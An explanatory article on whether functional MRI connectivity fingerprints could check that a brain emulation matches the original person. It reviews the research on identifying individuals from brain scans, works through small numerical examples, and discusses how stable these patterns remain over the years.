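# Functional connectivity fingerprinting as a check on whether a brain emulation matches the original person

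## What an emulation is and why brain scans might check it

Functional connectivity fingerprinting is a way of telling people apart by their brain activity. While a person lies in a scanner, activity in some parts of the brain rises and falls together and activity in other parts does not. The pattern of these correlations differs enough between people that researchers can often use it to pick an individual out of a group. Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, is the proposal to copy the working of a particular person's brain into a computer. An uploaded person, or that person's family, would want to know whether the process had changed them. The obvious way to find out is to talk to the emulation and give it tests. Another way might be to compare its internal activity with scans made while the person was alive. Nobody has been able to try this because no emulation of a human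 being exists, so the case for it comes from research with living people and some reasoning about what an emulation would be.

### Emulation and simulation

An emulation here means a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

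Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Its output may convincingly match the diarist's style and views. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. They also treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model can qualify as an emulation without being a faithful one.

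In the usual plan for building an emulation, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick, and image these with an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders then trace the neurons and their synapses to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modelers add electrical properties and run the resulting model. This process destroys the original brain, so any record of how it behaved when alive has to be made beforehand.

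### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The best-known attempt so far is a virtual fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of the fly walking toward food, stopping to clean itself and eating, and Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest result. The team joined an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, to an existing model of the fly's body. For example, simulated sugar on a leg activates taste neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, which changes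 the sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

Much of what a viewer sees comes from the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. The team chose the mappings between neurons and movement partly by hand, and used only a handful of descending neurons, while a fly has over 1,000. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The model neurons are also crude. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the underlying brain model gives every neuron the same parameters and sets the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one global constant.

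Outside assessments were harsh about the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and leave the video looking much the same. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the connection between them until the fly walked. The experiment was not an exact rerun of Eon's set-up. Brunton's group linked brain and body with deep reinforcement learning, and The Transmitter reports that Eon did too, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen mappings. Still, the experiment shows that a walking fly proves little about the brain model attached to it. Philip Shiu, Eon's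 head of engineering and a co-author of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A newer map covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games. Mineault examined their demonstrations and concluded in September 2026 that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with public source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, the developer had trained the fly on a single music track, and it could not play others.

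Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Large computers can run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but these are feasibility tests that use simplified neurons and don't copy any particular person's brain.

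The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. A model that learns from recordings alone would be a simulation by the definition above. But the scans, at about 140 hours per person, are the kind of record that researchers might someday want to compare an emulation against.

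### What behavioral tests can miss

Observers could inspect the fly model to see where its behavior came from. They would be much more tempted to judge an emulated person by behavior, because a copy that talks, remembers your wedding and laughs at the right jokes is persuasive.

One weakness of behavioral testing is that it can miss rare differences. Suppose an emulation would respond differently from the original in one situation out of every thousand, and a battery of tests samples a thousand situations at random. The chance that the battery includes none of the situations where they differ is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Real batteries are worse than random samples in one respect, because they include only situations that can be set up in a testing room. They mostly can't test how the person would act after a bereavement or with a great deal of money at stake.

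Damage from copying could easily go unnoticed in these gaps. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of synapses that the tracing software overlooks. If synapses store memories, such omissions could erase or distort some of them, much as retrograde amnesia does. A tester would notice only if they happened to ask about a lost memory and knew the right answer. Linssen and Koene also point out that people who take psychological tests may exaggerate, answer carelessly or present themselves in a good light, sometimes without meaning to. An emulation would have good reason to present itself in a good light if its legal standing depended on passing.

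The other weakness of judging an emulation by task performance is that a model can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism, as the worm-driven fly shows. This is the main complaint in the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, wants validation to test correspondence, meaning whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as the animal's.

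Nobody can test a copy in every possible situation, so predictions about how it would behave in the untested ones rely largely on evidence about its internal mechanism. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that people who want to be uploaded care about their thoughts and feelings as well as their behavior. Still, there is some merit to the argument that a copy's internal workings would hardly matter if it behaved like the original in every possible situation. An internal difference may be harmless, and finding one does not by itself show that the person has changed.

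### Two tiers of tests

Linssen and Koene, who both work at Carboncopies, propose testing at both levels. They assume that emulation will work and ask how to choose between better and worse versions, given that more biological detail requires more money and computing power. They judge versions by fidelity, meaning how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person.

One tier concerns network dynamics, the activity of the simulated neurons. The measures include firing rates, the distribution of intervals between spikes, the strength of correlations between neurons' activity over various timescales, and the network's responses to stimuli. Some of these would catch faults in the computation itself, such as artificial synchrony from time steps that are too long. The measures also include the eigendecomposition of the correlation matrix, which captures information that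 simpler summaries lose.

A correlation matrix is a square table of the correlations between every pair of *n* recorded neurons, with ones down the diagonal. Eigendecomposition re-expresses the table as *n* patterns of joint activity. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the total variation it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to *n*. For example, if four neurons form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and zero between the pairs, the average correlation is 0.3 and the eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If every pair in a second network of four neurons correlates at 0.3, the average is the same, but the eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The second network has one dominant pattern instead of two, but a comparison of averages would pass it as a copy of the first.

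The other tier consists of cognitive and behavioral tests. Many are standard psychological tests, such as the N-back task, in which a person watches a sequence of letters and responds when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. Others are personal, such as questions about private memories or aptitude tests in the person's profession. In all of these tests, the aim is for the emulation to match the original's profile rather than to score high. Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic too.

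They acknowledge that this is unfinished. There is no agreed battery at either level, it is unclear which scores would be good enough, and nobody can yet tell in general what a pattern of spikes means. They consider even a comprehensive battery a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity.

They also raise a problem that better tests would not solve. Losing one's body and waking up in a computer is an enormous change, and it might reasonably alter a person's personality, desires and goals. A changed score could then mean either that the copying went wrong or that a faithful copy is reacting as the original would have. Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload, under defined conditions, before the copy has adjusted much. That seems sensible, but it only reduces the problem, since some of the shock would presumably be immediate. A comparison of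 brain scans would be ambiguous in the same way.

### What a scanner can supply

To use the network tier on a person, a tester needs measurements from that person's living brain. These are harder to get than measurements from an emulation, whose simulated neurons would be stored as numbers in a computer's memory. Recordings of single neurons in humans come only from clinical settings, such as surgery, and sample tiny volumes of tissue. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or functional MRI, is the main way to measure the whole brain in reasonable spatial detail without opening the skull.

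Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons itself. When neurons in some part of the brain become more active, fresh blood flows in and changes the balance of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor blood there. The scanner can detect this change because the two kinds of blood have different magnetic properties. The resulting blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is slow, peaking around five seconds after the neural activity. A typical scan captures the brain every second or two as a grid of cubes, each a few millimeters wide. A researcher quoted in UCSF Magazine's *Building a Silicon Brain* calls it "a very coarse measurement" that reflects what happens across hundreds of thousands of neurons.

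Researchers usually use an atlas to divide the brain into a few hundred regions and average the signal within each one, which gives one time series per region. Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between two of these series. It is most often measured as their correlation, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation ranges from −1, when the two signals change in exact proportion but in opposite directions, to 1, when they change in exact proportion in the same direction. With 300 regions, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, each with its own correlation.

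The name "functional connectivity" is a little misleading, because activity in two regions can correlate strongly without a direct connection between them if a third region drives both. A connectome of the kind the fly researchers use maps physical connections, and neither kind of map can simply be derived from the other.

Many of these scans take place in the resting state, with the person lying still and no set task. The brain remains active, and the correlations between regions still show up clearly. Resting scans suit the checking of an emulation quite well. The Carboncopies Foundation wants an emulated fly's internal dynamics to match the biological ones during a task and, "more importantly", outside one, where no task steers the model toward the expected output.

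A table of correlations between brain regions can be analysed with the same mathematics as the table of correlations between neurons in Linssen and Koene's list. But they wrote about spikes, and extending the idea to brain scans is an extra step that loses nearly all the detail, since a great many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same regional averages. Zanichelli and colleagues give functional MRI little space because it cannot resolve the individual neurons that an emulation has to get right. Scans are therefore a poor basis for building an emulation, but it is less clear whether they are good enough to detect a faulty one.

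### Similar, or the same individual

Any such comparison measures similarity. People who ask whether an upload is "really" the person are often asking about what philosophers call numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two copies of a novel can match word for word and still be two books. The worn copy on your shelf is numerically identical to the cleaner one you bought ten years ago, because it is the same object, but not to any other copy.

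Running the same emulation twice shows the difference between matching a person and being that person. Both runs start from the same file, so under the same conditions both would match the reference scans equally well. But they are two separate runs, and could have different conversations. If each were numerically the same individual as the original, then by ordinary logic they would be the same individual as each other. Some philosophers accept that a person can branch. Others hold that a person ends with the biological brain, however good the copy, and others that survival is only continuity of memory and character. They could all agree on how closely the scans match and still disagree about whether either run is the original person.

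## How a person is identified from a brain scan

The usual method for measuring how closely two brain scans match is fairly simple mathematically. It turns each scan into a long list of correlations and then correlates the two lists. Researchers developed it for identification, which means finding which person in a database a scan belongs to. Checking an emulation would be closer to verification, since the tester already knows whom the emulation is supposed to match. But the calculation would be the same up to the final decision, and the best-known evidence that scans can tell people apart comes from identification.

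### From a recording to a list of edges

The raw signal reflects breathing, heartbeat and head movements as well as neural activity, so the first step is to clean it. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, worked mainly with scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans of healthy adults. The project's software had already removed slow drifts and signals that looked like artifacts. Byrge and Kennedy then removed the part of each signal that followed the average of the whole cortex, and discarded every frame in which the head had moved by 0.39 millimeters or more. Other laboratories clean their data differently, and *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* tests identification as a way to compare these methods.

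The next step is to average the signal within each region. One of the project's resting scans lasts about 14 minutes and contains 1,200 frames, so an atlas of 360 regions reduces it to a table with 360 rows and 1,200 columns. The researcher then correlates every row with every other row. If x_i(t) is the signal in region i at frame t, and x̄_i is its average over the scan, the correlation between regions i and j is

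r_ij = Σ_t (x_i(t) − x̄_i)(x_j(t) − x̄_j) / √[ Σ_t (x_i(t) − x̄_i)² × Σ_t (x_j(t) − x̄_j)² ]

Researchers call the correlation between each pair of regions an edge. With each pair counted once, n regions give n(n − 1)/2 edges, or 35,778 for an atlas of 268 regions and 64,620 for one of 360.

Researchers choose the number of regions in a brain atlas partly for convenience. Emily Finn, who led the best-known identification study at Yale University, wrote in The Conversation that the number of functional regions in the brain is an open question. The Yale group used 268 because its earlier work had found that 200 to 300 regions were enough to detect subtle effects without making the computation too slow.

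Byrge and Kennedy also apply Fisher's z-transformation to each correlation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches the scale near its ends. A correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.55, and 0.9 becomes about 1.47. A given difference between two strong correlations then counts for more than the same difference between two weak ones.

The finished list is the connectivity fingerprint. Its order is fixed, so the 500th entry, for example, refers to the same pair of regions in everybody.

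### Finding the closest match

Suppose that researchers have scanned a group of people and stored their lists as a database. They scan one of these people again on another day and call the new list the target. They then correlate the target with every list in the database, using the same formula as before, except that the sums now run over edges instead of frames. The predicted identity is the person whose stored list gives the highest correlation:

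predicted person = the k that maximizes corr(target, database list k)

The researchers repeat this for everyone, and the accuracy is the percentage of predictions that are right.

An imaginary example with three people and four regions, A to D, is small enough to check by hand. Four regions give six edges. Here are the lists from two days of scanning, without Fisher's transformation:

| Scan | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
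|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, day 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ben, day 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chloe, day 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ana, day 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ben, day 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chloe, day 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The day 1 scans serve as the database. Correlating each day 2 list with each day 1 list gives nine numbers:

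| Target | Ana, day 1 | Ben, day 1 | Chloe, day 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, day 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.48 | Ana (right) |
| Ben, day 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.43 | Ana (wrong) |
| Chloe, day 2 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.94 | Chloe (right) |

The method identifies Ana correctly because her second scan matches her own first scan best, but it mistakes Ben for Ana. On day 1 his A–C edge was much stronger than hers and his B–C edge was weaker, but by day 2 both had moved most or all of the way toward her values. His two scans are still quite similar, at 0.84, but his second scan is closer to Ana's first. If she had not been in the database, the method would have identified him correctly. Success therefore depends on who else is in the database as well as on how stable the person's connectivity is.

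The procedure always names someone, which matters little for sorting living people but a great deal for checking a copy. If the target scan came from a person outside the database, the method would still name whoever had the closest scan, however poor the match.

A correlation also ignores the overall level and spread of the numbers. If every edge in Chloe's second scan were half as strong, the correlation with her first scan would still be 0.94. An emulation whose connections between regions had all weakened in proportion would pass as easily as a perfect one, so a tester would have to compare the average edge strength separately.

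### The identification experiments

A group based at Oregon Health & Science University had the idea of a personal fingerprint in brain activity before the Yale study, and used a different calculation. Miranda-Dominguez, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Connectotyping*, predicted the activity of each region at a given moment as a weighted sum of the activity of all the others at that moment:

x_i(t) ≈ Σ_j w_ij x_j(t), with j running over every region except i

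The weights make up a model of one person's brain. The researchers can identify whose brain a new recording comes from by checking whose weights predict it best. Weights carry somewhat different information from correlations. Two regions that correlate only because a third drives them both can have a weight near zero between them, since the sum already includes the third region's activity.

Miranda-Dominguez and colleagues scanned 27 healthy adults and found that much of each person's model was common to everyone. Connections in the frontal and parietal cortex, which support attention and other higher functions, were the most useful for telling people apart. The researchers could also use the models to recognize a person at a later date, but they tested this on only five people, who returned for another scan a week after the first.

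The group also found individual patterns in 11 anesthetized macaques, so the patterns apparently don't depend on being awake. Finding one in an emulation would therefore not be evidence that the emulation was conscious. But each monkey had only one scanning session, which makes it hard to tell whether a pattern is lasting or reflects the circumstances of that session.

The Yale study followed in 2015. Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues used scans of a much larger group, 126 participants in the Human Connectome Project. Each person had six scans over two days, two of them at rest. In each of the other four, the person did a working-memory task, listened to a story and solved math problems, looked at emotional faces, or moved different parts of the body. The researchers took one person's profile from one session as the target and all 126 profiles from another session as the database, and matched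 them by correlation as above. Guessing would give the right answer less than 1 percent of the time.

According to Scientific American's *“Brainprints” Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*, the method picked the right person 93 to 94 percent of the time when it compared one resting scan with a database of the other resting scans. It therefore misidentified about eight of the 126 people. When at least one of the two sessions involved a task, accuracy fell to between 54 and 87 percent, depending on the pair.

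The lower figures are still far above chance, and Finn concluded that a brain doing two different things looks more like itself than like another brain doing the same thing. The matching experiment does not quite test that. When a working-memory scan is matched against a database of resting scans, nobody in the database is doing the same task as the target, so the experiment never compares the same person doing something else with a different person doing the same thing. Finn also wrote in The Conversation that people "always look most like themselves", which is too strong, because at 54 percent accuracy nearly half of the participants looked most like somebody else.

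Some of the drop may also come from having less data. *Constructing Compact Signatures for Individual Fingerprinting of Brain Connectomes* (Ravindra, Drineas and Grama, 2021) reports that the project's task scans range from 176 to about 400 frames, compared with 1,200 for a resting scan, and that correlations from a short recording are noisier. Whatever the causes, anyone comparing an emulation with a reference scan would do well to run the emulation in the same condition as the person and for the same length of time.

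Finn and colleagues then divided the brain into eight networks, which are groups of regions that tend to be active together, and repeated the matching with the edges of particular networks. The frontoparietal networks did best. They link the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with the parietal cortex further back, and help to control attention. Using only these edges, the method identified people from resting scans 98 to 99 percent of the time, and 80 to 90 percent of the time for most other pairs of sessions. (The same networks were the most closely related to scores on a reasoning test.)

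Leaving out most of the brain improves the result because every edge counts equally in the correlation, including those that are mostly noise. Byrge and Kennedy point out that regions near the sinuses and the brainstem give poor signals, and that their edges can obscure some of the useful ones.

Other groups have since repeated the result. Horien (2018) describes a replication on the same project's scans, in which accuracy was lower for a separate set of scans with coarser resolution in space and time. A more recent paper, *Spine-prints* (2026), which extends fingerprinting to the spinal cord, lists scan length, the time between scans, and clinical or cognitive conditions among the factors that affect accuracy. The 98 or 99 percent figure comes from healthy young adults whom the project scanned twice within days, using unusually good equipment. Someone leaving reference scans for an emulation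 could arrange to use good equipment, but probably could not choose to be scanned while young or healthy.

### How few edges are enough

Byrge and Kennedy asked how much of the list the method really needs. They had 3,333 resting scans from 835 people, usually four per person, and split the people into two halves. They used one half only to work out which edges are most distinctive. A good edge for telling people apart varies a lot between people and little between scans of the same person, so they scored each edge by a ratio:

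distinctiveness = (spread between people, averaged over sessions) / (spread between sessions, averaged over people)

Spread here is the standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means the edge differs more from person to person than from day to day.

They then tried to identify the 414 people in the other half using only the top-scoring edges. Each scan had up to three correct matches, the other scans of the same person, among more than 1,600 scans of other people. With the 360-region atlas, as few as 40 of the 64,620 edges (about 0.06 percent) were enough for near-perfect identification. For most of the other atlases, 40 to 60 edges were enough, even though the full lists ranged from 1,225 to 124,750 edges. Fewer than 60 edges also worked when they cut the recordings to seven minutes.

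The study's design could have produced this result. A person's other scan from the same day might be an unfairly easy match, and some participants in the project are related to each other. Byrge and Kennedy repeated the analysis without same-day matches, and again with only unrelated people, and got similar results. They also replicated the finding in 48 people scanned at Indiana University, both at rest and while watching movie trailers, although it is easier to identify a person in a group that small.

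Byrge and Kennedy also showed that the method can identify people without those 40 edges. With the most finely divided atlases, it still worked when they removed the most distinctive 15 percent of edges. It also worked when they removed any one of seven large networks, including the frontoparietal network. A random selection of 323 edges, or 0.5 percent of the list, gave an average accuracy above 98 percent. The method works with such different sets of edges because nearly every edge contains a little information about whose brain it is. In the main dataset, 99.98 percent of edges had a ratio above 1, and the median ratio was 1.45.

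Ravindra and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They ranked edges by how strongly each one influences the main patterns of variation across a group, which requires only one scan per person. Using a small set of top-ranked edges from one session, they identified people with about 93 percent accuracy in data they had not used to choose the edges. Frontal and parietal regions were again prominent.

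These findings are less surprising given how little information is needed to tell a few hundred people apart. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers, enough to give each of 414 people a different one. Edges are noisier than yes-or-no answers and overlap in what they measure, so nine would not be enough, but each scan gives a list of 64,620. Successful identification shows only that this list contains enough information to choose among the people in the database, which is far less than would be needed to describe any one of them.

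An emulation could therefore be matched to the right person even if most of its connectivity pattern were wrong. Byrge and Kennedy did not test this case, because they left edges out of both scans, whereas a faulty emulation would include edges with wrong values. Wrong values lower the correlation, but not necessarily enough to prevent identification, because the person's own scan only has to correlate with the emulation's more strongly than anyone else's does.

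In the example above, suppose that Chloe's day 2 list came from an emulation of her, and that the copying had destroyed the link between C and D, reducing that edge from 0.4 to zero. The correlation with her own first scan would drop from 0.94 to 0.84, while the correlation with Ana's, the next closest match, would drop from 0.60 to 0.19. Ana's correlation would fall more because her C–D edge is one of her strongest, at 0.6, whereas Chloe's was only 0.3 on day 1. The damage would therefore increase Chloe's lead over Ana from 0.34 to 0.65, so the damaged copy would be identified as Chloe by a wider margin than the intact one.

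A more realistic fault might be a copy that is partly generic. If modelers couldn't determine some property of the neurons from the original brain's preserved tissue, they might fill the gap with values typical of people in general. Suppose that half of the edges in the resulting emulation took the population's average values and the other half were right. The average half would resemble everybody to some degree and nobody in particular, except perhaps people close to average. The correct half would contain over 32,000 edges, about a hundred times as many as Byrge and Kennedy needed when they chose edges at random. The method would very likely identify the right person, even though half of what distinguished that person, as far as a scanner can measure it, was gone.

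Identification uses little of the information in the 64,620 numbers. They could also be compared one by one, or network by network, and the half-generic copy would then look wrong. But Byrge and Kennedy caution that they don't know whether the edges that best distinguish people are related to differences in their behavior.

### A continuous score, and a way to raise it

Accuracy is a crude measure of how well fingerprinting works. It treats a narrow win and a runaway win alike, and once it nears 100 percent it has no room to register improvement. Amico and Goñi (2018), in *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes*, introduced a continuous score that they call differential identifiability. They correlate everyone's first scan with everyone's second, which gives a square table like the one for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The average along the diagonal, where each person's scans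 meet each other, is I_self. The average of all the other entries is I_others. The score is

I_diff = (I_self − I_others) × 100

For the three imaginary people, I_self is 0.91 and I_others is 0.56, so the score is 35. A group can score higher if its members become more consistent or if they become less like each other. Because the score is an average, it does not show that the method misidentified Ben.

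Amico and Goñi used it to tune a method for removing noise. They took 100 unrelated participants in the Human Connectome Project and an atlas of 374 regions, which gives 69,751 edges. For each run they drew 80 people at random, with two scans each, and put the 160 lists side by side in one table. They then applied principal component analysis, a close relative of the eigendecomposition that Linssen and Koene want to use on emulated neurons. It finds a set of patterns, called components, such that every list in the table is a weighted sum of them:

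list = its own average + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m

Here c₁ is the component that accounts for the most variation among the lists, c₂ accounts for the next most, and so on. The weights w differ from scan to scan, but the whole group shares the same components. The reconstruction is exact only when the sum includes all the components.

They expected the largest components to reflect what human brains have in common, the middle ones to reflect differences between people, and the smallest to be mostly noise. So they rebuilt every list from the first m components and looked for the value of m that gave the highest differential identifiability, which was 80 for resting scans. When they averaged the two runs from each day, the reconstruction raised identification accuracy from 94 to 98 percent with the first day's scans as targets, and from 93 to 97 percent with the second day's. After reconstruction,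 200 frames (less than two and a half minutes of scanning) gave higher differential identifiability than all 1,200 frames (about 14 minutes) had given before it.

Each run also included 80 people, which is probably not a coincidence. If each person's two scans were identical, the table would contain only 80 different lists, and 80 components would always be enough to rebuild them. Further components would be needed only for differences between two scans of the same person. Cutting the sum off at around the number of people therefore discards much of what changes between scans of the same person.

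Some of the improvement is nearly guaranteed by the method, because the calculation used both scans of every person. Amico and Goñi guarded against this by taking the components from one day's scans and using them to rebuild the other day's. Each person's two scans still became more alike, but the same people were scanned on both days, so the test doesn't show how well the components would work for someone outside the group.

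Discarding day-to-day variation makes sense for identification but may be less helpful for other purposes. Finn and Rosenberg (2021) warn that a procedure that improves fingerprinting doesn't always yield more meaningful information about the person. They think fingerprints will be useful mainly for understanding and predicting behavior, and that identification is not a goal in itself.

Reconstruction could also hide faults in an emulation. A tester might rebuild the emulation's list from components taken from scans of living people. If a fault produces a pattern never seen in living people, such as the artificial synchrony that can result from overly long time steps, those components may be unable to represent it. Reconstruction would then remove that pattern along with the noise, and the rebuilt list might match the reference scan better than the original list did. A tester who wanted to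 use reconstruction should also measure how much of the emulation's list it removes, and compare this with how much it removes from an ordinary repeat scan of a living person.

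## How long the pattern lasts and what it is made of

A reference scan could be many years old by the time anyone has an emulation to compare it with. If a person's pattern drifts between the scan and death, even a perfect copy of the person at death would match the scan poorly. Functional MRI measures blood in a living head, so two scans of one person might resemble each other partly because of that person's blood vessels or breathing, and an emulation might have neither.

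### From one day to thirteen years

Most of the identification rates in the previous section come from scans a few days apart at most. Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, compared short and long intervals in the same group. They scanned 140 healthy people aged 12 to 30 at rest, gave them a task for about 40 minutes, and scanned them at rest again. About a year and a half later, 93 of them repeated the whole procedure.

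The researchers counted two scans as the same person's if their lists of edges correlated above a set threshold. This is closer to verification than to the Yale group's search for the best match. Raising the threshold rejects more pairs from different people but also more pairs from the same person, so they tried the whole range and summarized the results as an area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random pair of scans from one person correlates more strongly than a random pair from two different people. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

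The average AUC was 0.97 for scans on the same day and 0.91 for scans a year and a half apart. (The body of the paper gives 0.94 for the same day, but the abstract gives 0.94 as the average of all the comparisons.) An AUC of 0.91 is much weaker than an identification accuracy of 91 percent. If each of 92 strangers has a 9 percent chance of matching a person's old scan better than the person's own new scan does, about eight of them will on average. A few people with very poor matches could account for much of that average of eight.

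Seventy-six of the adults also had a separate session a few hours later, and the method recognized them about equally well, so its accuracy probably didn't depend on the person's head staying in the scanner between scans. Teenagers did about as well as adults in most of the comparisons. The Oregon group's later paper, *Heritability of the human connectome*, reports that its models could recognize children after more than two years.

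The decline looks steeper in *Individual Discriminative Ability of Resting Functional Brain Connectivity* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used data from 200 people in the Human Connectome Project to choose the most distinctive edges, then tried to identify 682 other adults from four sites. Accuracy fell from over 90 percent for scans within a month of each other to 66 percent for scans two to three years apart. Random noise alone is unlikely to explain this drop, since it should affect scans a day apart just as much.

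The drift may still be small. In *Functional brain organization is stable within individuals across years*, Lee, Dworetsky and colleagues recorded at least an hour of data per person each time, several times the usual amount. They followed ten young adults over one to three years and three adults over eight to 13 years, and found that the layout of each person's networks stayed largely the same. This is compatible with the result from Ni and colleagues. An hour of data gives a clear pattern that remains recognizable after a small drift, whereas in a short, noisy recording the same drift may be enough to make a stranger's scan the closest match.

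Thirteen healthy people is a small sample, and someone preparing for an upload might well be old. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* reports that individuals were identifiable at every age in a group of 483 people aged 18 to 89. But the study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone from youth to old age.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, so it can measure stability without relying on blood flow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Specificity and Permanence of Electroencephalography Functional Connectivity*, recorded 15 people at rest six times over six months. They trained a classifier on the first day's data and tested how accurately it identified the person from a two-second segment, where guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. One version used Granger causality, which measures how much the past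 of one electrode's signal helps to predict another's future. Its accuracy fell from 94 percent on the second day to 77 percent after six months. Another version used mutual information, which measures dependence, including relationships a correlation would miss. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 63 percent over the same period.

Zhang and colleagues describe the drop from 94 to 77 percent as slight, but it seems larger than that. Some of it may come from electrodes sitting in slightly different places each time. EEG avoids the problem of blood flow, but it isn't a pure measure of neural activity because the skull and scalp also shape the voltages.

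A tester can allow for drift by measuring how well living people match their own scans from equally long ago. If a person's last reference scan is three years old, the emulation should only have to match it as well as the person would have. Regular scans throughout life would be better, because they would show how fast that person's pattern was changing.

### What survives in a growing brain

Infants are harder to identify because their brains change much faster. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unique local gradient-based functional fingerprints enable precisely identifying individual infants over ages*, studied 103 infants and toddlers with at least two scans each. The average gap between scans ranged from 147 to 298 days, depending on which of a child's scans they compared. They identified 41 to 76 percent of the children using the ordinary lists of edges.

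They then tried a different kind of fingerprint, a map of the places on the cortex where connectivity changes abruptly. These places tend to be the borders between functional areas. With these maps and a new matching rule, which let each point on the cortex vote for the child it matched best, they identified 98 to 100 percent of the children. The new rule made little difference, since they still identified 97 to 99 percent using the maps with the ordinary rule.

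So the position of the borders seems to last better than the strength of the connections. This stability helps with identifying babies, but it is a reason for caution when using fingerprints to check a copy. A child can do far more at 16 months than at six months, so a fingerprint that matches across that gap must depend on something that learning leaves nearly unchanged. The same is true to a lesser extent of the adults whom Lee and colleagues followed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stable layout reflects "persistent features of personal identity", but people learn and forget a great deal in 13 years. A copy could have the right layout and still lack much of what the person had learned.

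In premature newborns, brain anatomy is already more distinctive than brain activity. *The developing brain structural and functional connectome fingerprint* compares two scans of each baby from around the time of birth. Maps of physical connections identified 62 percent of the babies, compared with 10 percent for functional connectivity.

### Scan length and the number of people

Scan length can matter as much as the time between scans. Kardan, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Resting-state functional connectivity identifies individuals*, compared two recordings from a single session with an infant or toddler, so development could not have affected the result. With about four minutes of usable data in each recording, they identified 62 percent of the sessions correctly. Adding about a minute raised this to 73 percent, the highest rate they reached.

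They also measured the reliability of single edges with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of an edge's variation that comes from consistent differences between people. It averaged 0.20 in their sample, and they cite about 0.29 for adults. Most of the variation in a typical edge is therefore noise or a passing state. Identification still works because the noise largely averages out over tens of thousands of edges.

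This limits the idea of checking a copy edge by edge, which would otherwise be a good way to catch a partly generic emulation. One short reference scan is too noisy for it, but averaging several scans helps. If one scan has reliability r and the noise is independent from scan to scan, the average of k scans has reliability

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.29, ten scans give a reliability of 0.80. Anyone who wants their emulation checked in detail should probably spend many hours in a scanner.

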